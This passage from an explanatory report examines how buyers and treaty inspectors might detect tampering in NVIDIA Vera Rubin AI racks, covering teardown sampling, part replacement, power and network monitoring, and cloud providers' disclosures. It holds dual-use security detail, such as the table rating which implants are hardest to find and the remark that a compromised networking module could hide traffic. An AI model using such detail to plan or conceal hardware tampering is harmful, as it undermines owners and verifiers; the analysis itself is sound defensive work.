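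Inspectors cannot visit every supplier. CNBC reported that the cooling, power and other parts for Nvidia's Vera Rubin come from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

### Custody and random teardown

Custody controls such as guarded trucks and numbered seals protect every rack in a shipment, while a teardown program helps only if the sample includes an altered tray. Spare modules travel in much smaller boxes than a two-ton rack, so they are easier to remove unnoticed. TechRepublic reports that a main board slides out of its tray in seconds, which speeds up repairs but also makes it easier to substitute an altered board. Buyers should therefore guard spares as carefully as complete racks.

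Unlike custody controls, random teardown on arrival can also catch tampering done at the factory. The buyer should choose the trays after delivery, so that nobody in the supply chain can prepare clean ones. Thummala and colleagues estimate that methods such as CT scanning and dissection take days to weeks per device, so companies use them only on small samples.

Shipping records can reduce the number of trays a buyer needs to check. Suppose all five altered trays are among 1,000 that spent a night in the same warehouse. Checking 450 of those gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one as checking 4,500 from the whole order. But if the buyer suspects the wrong warehouse, the inspection will find none of them.

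### Replacing the most exposed parts

A buyer can also replace a suspect part without finding out whether it has been altered. The management module is a good one to replace because it can control the rest of the tray. NVIDIA lets customers supply their own management, power and general networking modules if they fit the standard connectors. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to use their own networking modules, and say these companies usually also design their own management modules.

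Some customers install their own management modules instead of NVIDIA's standard one. The stated reasons are cost and customers' preferences, but the practice also has a security benefit, because tampering with NVIDIA's module would not affect these customers. Smaller cloud companies are more likely to use NVIDIA's modules, but they could still replace plug-in transceivers with ones they bought separately without revealing where they would use them.

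Replacing parts helps only if the new parts come from a safer source, and the original main boards remain in place. For most buyers, custody controls and replacing a few carefully chosen parts are probably better value than taking apart thousands of trays to inspect them.

### Monitoring power and network traffic

An implant that passes inspection may be detectable when it starts working. Thummala and colleagues review research in which power use or radio emissions exposed unauthorized code on small devices. Radio measurements are sensitive to noise and probe position, and many of the detection programs need training examples of malicious behavior.

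Power monitoring is much harder on a whole AI rack. A Vera Rubin rack can draw over 200 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware, so a one-watt implant would add less than 0.0005% at that load. NVIDIA's design also moves power between chips as the workload changes and uses capacitors to smooth sudden swings, which would make a small change even harder to detect. Measuring individual modules would be more sensitive. If a management module normally drew 20 watts, an extra watt would be a 5% increase.

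Network monitoring is more practical. An owner who already isolates the BMCs can also investigate any attempt they make to connect elsewhere. Monitoring would miss an implant that used its own radio, hid data in permitted traffic or shut the machine down on a timer.

Monitoring equipment should be separate from the equipment it monitors, because an altered switch could leave its own traffic out of the logs. In NVIDIA's standard design, the BlueField-4 networking module can manage all eight of a tray's other network chips, so an attacker who controlled that module might be able to hide traffic from the owner. Comparing traffic counts at both ends of a link, or copying the traffic to an independent monitor, would make traffic harder to hide.

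### What cloud companies disclose

Apple runs some of its AI features on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers as part of its Private Cloud Compute service. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so it cannot secretly change or delete old entries. The ledger makes it harder to add an unrecorded machine to the service, but it does not prove that a recorded machine was free of tampering when it arrived.

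Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. An attacker who stole one vendor's keys would still have to defeat the other's check. Having two checks does not help against an implant that neither can measure. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that attackers be unable to target a particular user's data without attempting to compromise the whole system, even if they can physically tamper with servers in the supply chain. This limits the damage from an implant that inspectors miss. If the system spread requests evenly over 10,000 servers and five were altered, each request would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching an altered server.

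Google states in its public security overview that it vets component vendors and works with them to check the security of their parts.

In these statements, the companies do not disclose how many machines they take apart, how often their tests miss an implant, or whether they have ever found one. Without this information, outsiders cannot calculate the chance that a cloud company would notice five altered trays.

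### What an inspector can realistically find

Detection depends on the type of tampering and on how many machines are affected. The table assumes a buyer who uses attestation and tears down a small sample of machines but does not have NVIDIA's chip layouts.

| Tampering | Chance of detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-working replica or cheaper GPU | Very high | It fails when the buyer switches it on or checks its identity |
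| Altered firmware in a part with sound attestation | High | The signed measurements change |
| Phone-sized tracker or extra circuit board | High in any tray the buyer opens | It is easy to see |
| Small implant in every tray | Moderate | One good teardown could reveal it, but the buyer may need the board's design |
| Altered transceiver or power supply | Low to moderate | Many cannot prove their identity, but the buyer can remove and test them |
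| Small implant in a few trays | Low | The sample will probably miss those trays, and a cold plate may hide the part |
| Extra chip inside another chip's package | Very low | Finding it usually means removing the package from the board |
| Hardware trojan in a GPU | Close to zero | The buyer has no layout to compare it with |

These are judgments, not measured rates. The published tests of impedance and radio-based detection used hobbyist boards, PCs and an ordinary server, so their results may not apply to a liquid-cooled AI tray.

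### Checking compliance with AI agreements

Governments might one day inspect AI hardware to verify an agreement that limits AI training. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could report how much computing a training run used or which other chips took part. A chip could also refuse to run without a valid license. They argue that countries may race ahead if they suspect rivals of cheating, and that reliable checks could reduce this pressure. The checks could be limited to high-end AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

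In this situation, the owner has a reason to tamper with the hardware, for example to disable a reporting function. The owner has much more time than someone who intercepts a shipment, can practice on spare chips, controls the building, and may have a government's help. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the owner's photographs, shipping records or choice of sample. They would have to apply their own seals and choose which trays to inspect.

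Sampling is more effective here because cheating on a large training run takes many chips. If the owner had altered 1,000 of 10,000 trays, a perfect test on a random sample of 30 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can sample only the trays that the owner declares. To find an undeclared data center, they would also need sales records, power data or intelligence.

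Inspections would have to be unannounced, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro smuggling case. NVIDIA's rack design also lets staff replace an NVLink switch tray while the rack keeps running, so inspectors could not count on an outage to reveal a swap made after an inspection. They would need seals that show when someone has removed a tray, or frequent surprise visits.

The owner may in turn suspect the inspectors of spying. A device that reports on a training run has to be close to valuable secrets, and the country that built it could have added an implant. Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads. One solution is to supply several identical instruments, choose one at random for the inspection, and let the side that didn't build them take apart some of the rest. This could work for a small monitoring device, but it would be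 much harder for a reporting function built into a GPU, because neither side can easily check billions of transistors.
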